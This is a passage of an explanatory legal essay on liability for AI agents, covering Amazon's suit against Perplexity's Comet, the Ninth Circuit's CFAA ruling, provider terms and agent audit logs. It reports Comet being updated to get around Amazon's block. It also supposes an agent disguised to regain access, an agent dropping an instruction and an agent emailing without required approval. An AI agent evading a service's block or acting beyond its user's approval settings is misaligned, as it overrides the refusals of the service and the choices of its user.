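Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Amazon's complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity from a lawyer for Amazon, accused the company of covertly intruding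 into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued days later.

Amazon argues that an agent should identify itself and that a store may decide whether to serve it. Perplexity replies that people are entitled to help. In a company post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity added on appeal that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising. A shop can also turn away a customer's human assistant, so Perplexity's comparison, though appealing, doesn't settle whether a store must serve an agent.

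In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Search Engine Journal reports that the judge treated the user's consent and the platform's authorisation as two separate requirements, much as in *Power Ventures*.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agentic AI. The judges reasoned in three steps:

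1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. Comet's assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion.
3. The user's browser contacted Amazon, so the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.

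The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. They reached the same result under California's computer access law.

The judges concluded that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers, so its authorisation didn't matter. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a service's refusal, and *Power Ventures* remains good law for a company that does access a service. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a negligence claim.

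On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The ruling relied on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly, so evidence that they had would undermine it.

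Amazon relies more on contract law in its new complaint and in its objections to Muse, Meta's personal agent. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon told shoppers in a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

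A breach-of-contract claim could succeed where a CFAA claim didn't. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a data company that had persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not unauthorised access. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

This could put users at risk, because they are the ones who accepted the store's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, since the court expressly allowed Amazon to regulate access through its terms of service. A store would probably rather close an account than sue a customer, but losing an account can still harm someone like Dana, who orders through it every week.

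### How this applies to a mailbox

Unlike Comet, an assistant connected to Gmail contacts Google directly from its maker's servers, which present Dana's token. That causes no problem under the CFAA while Google accepts the application. Suppose Google told the maker to stop, perhaps for ignoring Google's 2027 access rule, and the maker disguised the agent to get back in. The maker's situation would then be much more like Power Ventures' than Perplexity's, and Dana's consent would probably not protect it from liability.

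A personal agent that operates a browser on a cloud computer is harder to classify. If Dana asks one to book a truck, she directs it, but a machine run by the provider contacts the haulier's site. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may differ from Comet's when an agent contacts a service directly. The haulier could also object under its own terms, whatever Dana has agreed with the provider. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow either ruling.

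### What the provider's terms cover

Providers' terms generally leave most of the risk with users. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for the actions Claude took in response to their prompts. OpenAI's terms capped its liability to each consumer at $100 or the amount they had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240.

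A company like Dana's would normally have a business contract, and a large enough customer can negotiate a higher limit. Consumer law may also override some exclusions. Either way, the terms bind only the provider and its customer. The hinge supplier never agreed to them, so Dana's employer can't use Anthropic's or OpenAI's disclaimer as a reason not to pay the supplier's invoice.

A supplier also can't use its own terms to opt out of the Uniform Act's rule protecting an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent.

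### What the logs must show

The Uniform Act allows a party to prove who sent a message "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure was effective. For an assistant that shares Dana's account, these records would be the most useful:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Which application and which agent made the call | Whether Dana or the assistant sent the message |
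| Dana's request and her settings at that moment | Whether the assistant exceeded her instructions |
| Which messages the agent had read | Whether it misread a supplier or followed a planted instruction |
| The exact text sent, and what any approval screen displayed | Whether Dana approved that version |
| The model version and the result of each tool call | Whether the product malfunctioned |

Google's and Microsoft's logs cover part of the first row. The assistant's maker holds most of the rest, and the employer may end up facing it in court. An employer should therefore secure the right to export these records before it needs them. Storing every email the agent has read would create another copy of Dana's mailbox, so the log should store message identifiers instead of the text where possible.

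These records would rarely release Dana's employer from an order, because the order counts as the employer's whether she or the assistant sent it. They matter more in a dispute between Dana, her employer and the assistant's maker. If the log shows that Dana clicked "Allow" on an approval screen that displayed "4 March" next to the supplier's "03/04", it will be hard to blame the assistant alone.

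### Who should pay?

The case for holding Dana responsible, as the user, is that she chose the assistant, benefits from it and can decide when it must ask for her approval. If she faced no consequences for its mistakes, she would have less reason to check for them. But she can't inspect the model or tell when its software has dropped an instruction, as Summer Yue's apparently did. Studies of approval prompts also suggest that people miss many of the errors. Holding an employee responsible for a mistake that a reasonable person would probably have missed wouldn't prevent many mistakes.

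Her employer, as the company that deploys the assistant, is a better candidate. It can set limits for all its staff and insure against losses, and it already answers to outsiders for much of what employees do at work. The supplier also dealt with the company, not with Dana. But many employers have never decided whether to allow agents, since employees can often connect one themselves. A cabinet-making firm with ten staff may also understand the model no better than Dana does. That is a good reason to let the employer recover money from the assistant's maker, but not to leave the supplier with the loss.

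The provider knows most about how often its assistant fails and can correct a fault for every customer at once. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let an applicant pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers for which it screened job applications. The alleged agent was the company, not its software, so a provider can't assume that only its customers will face claims.

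The main objection to holding providers responsible is that they can't foresee what an error will cost. A misread date might delay a lunch or stop a factory, and the provider charges the same monthly fee either way. A provider liable for every such loss would probably raise its prices or stop letting the assistant send email. EU law avoids part of this problem by limiting what people can claim. Its product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damage to private property, so they wouldn't cover a company's freight bill.

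A fairer test would be whether the product did what its provider had promised. If Dana had selected "Always ask" and the assistant emailed the supplier without asking, the provider should pay for the freight. If she had chosen "Allow all actions" after a clear warning about mistakes, her employer would have a much weaker claim against the provider.
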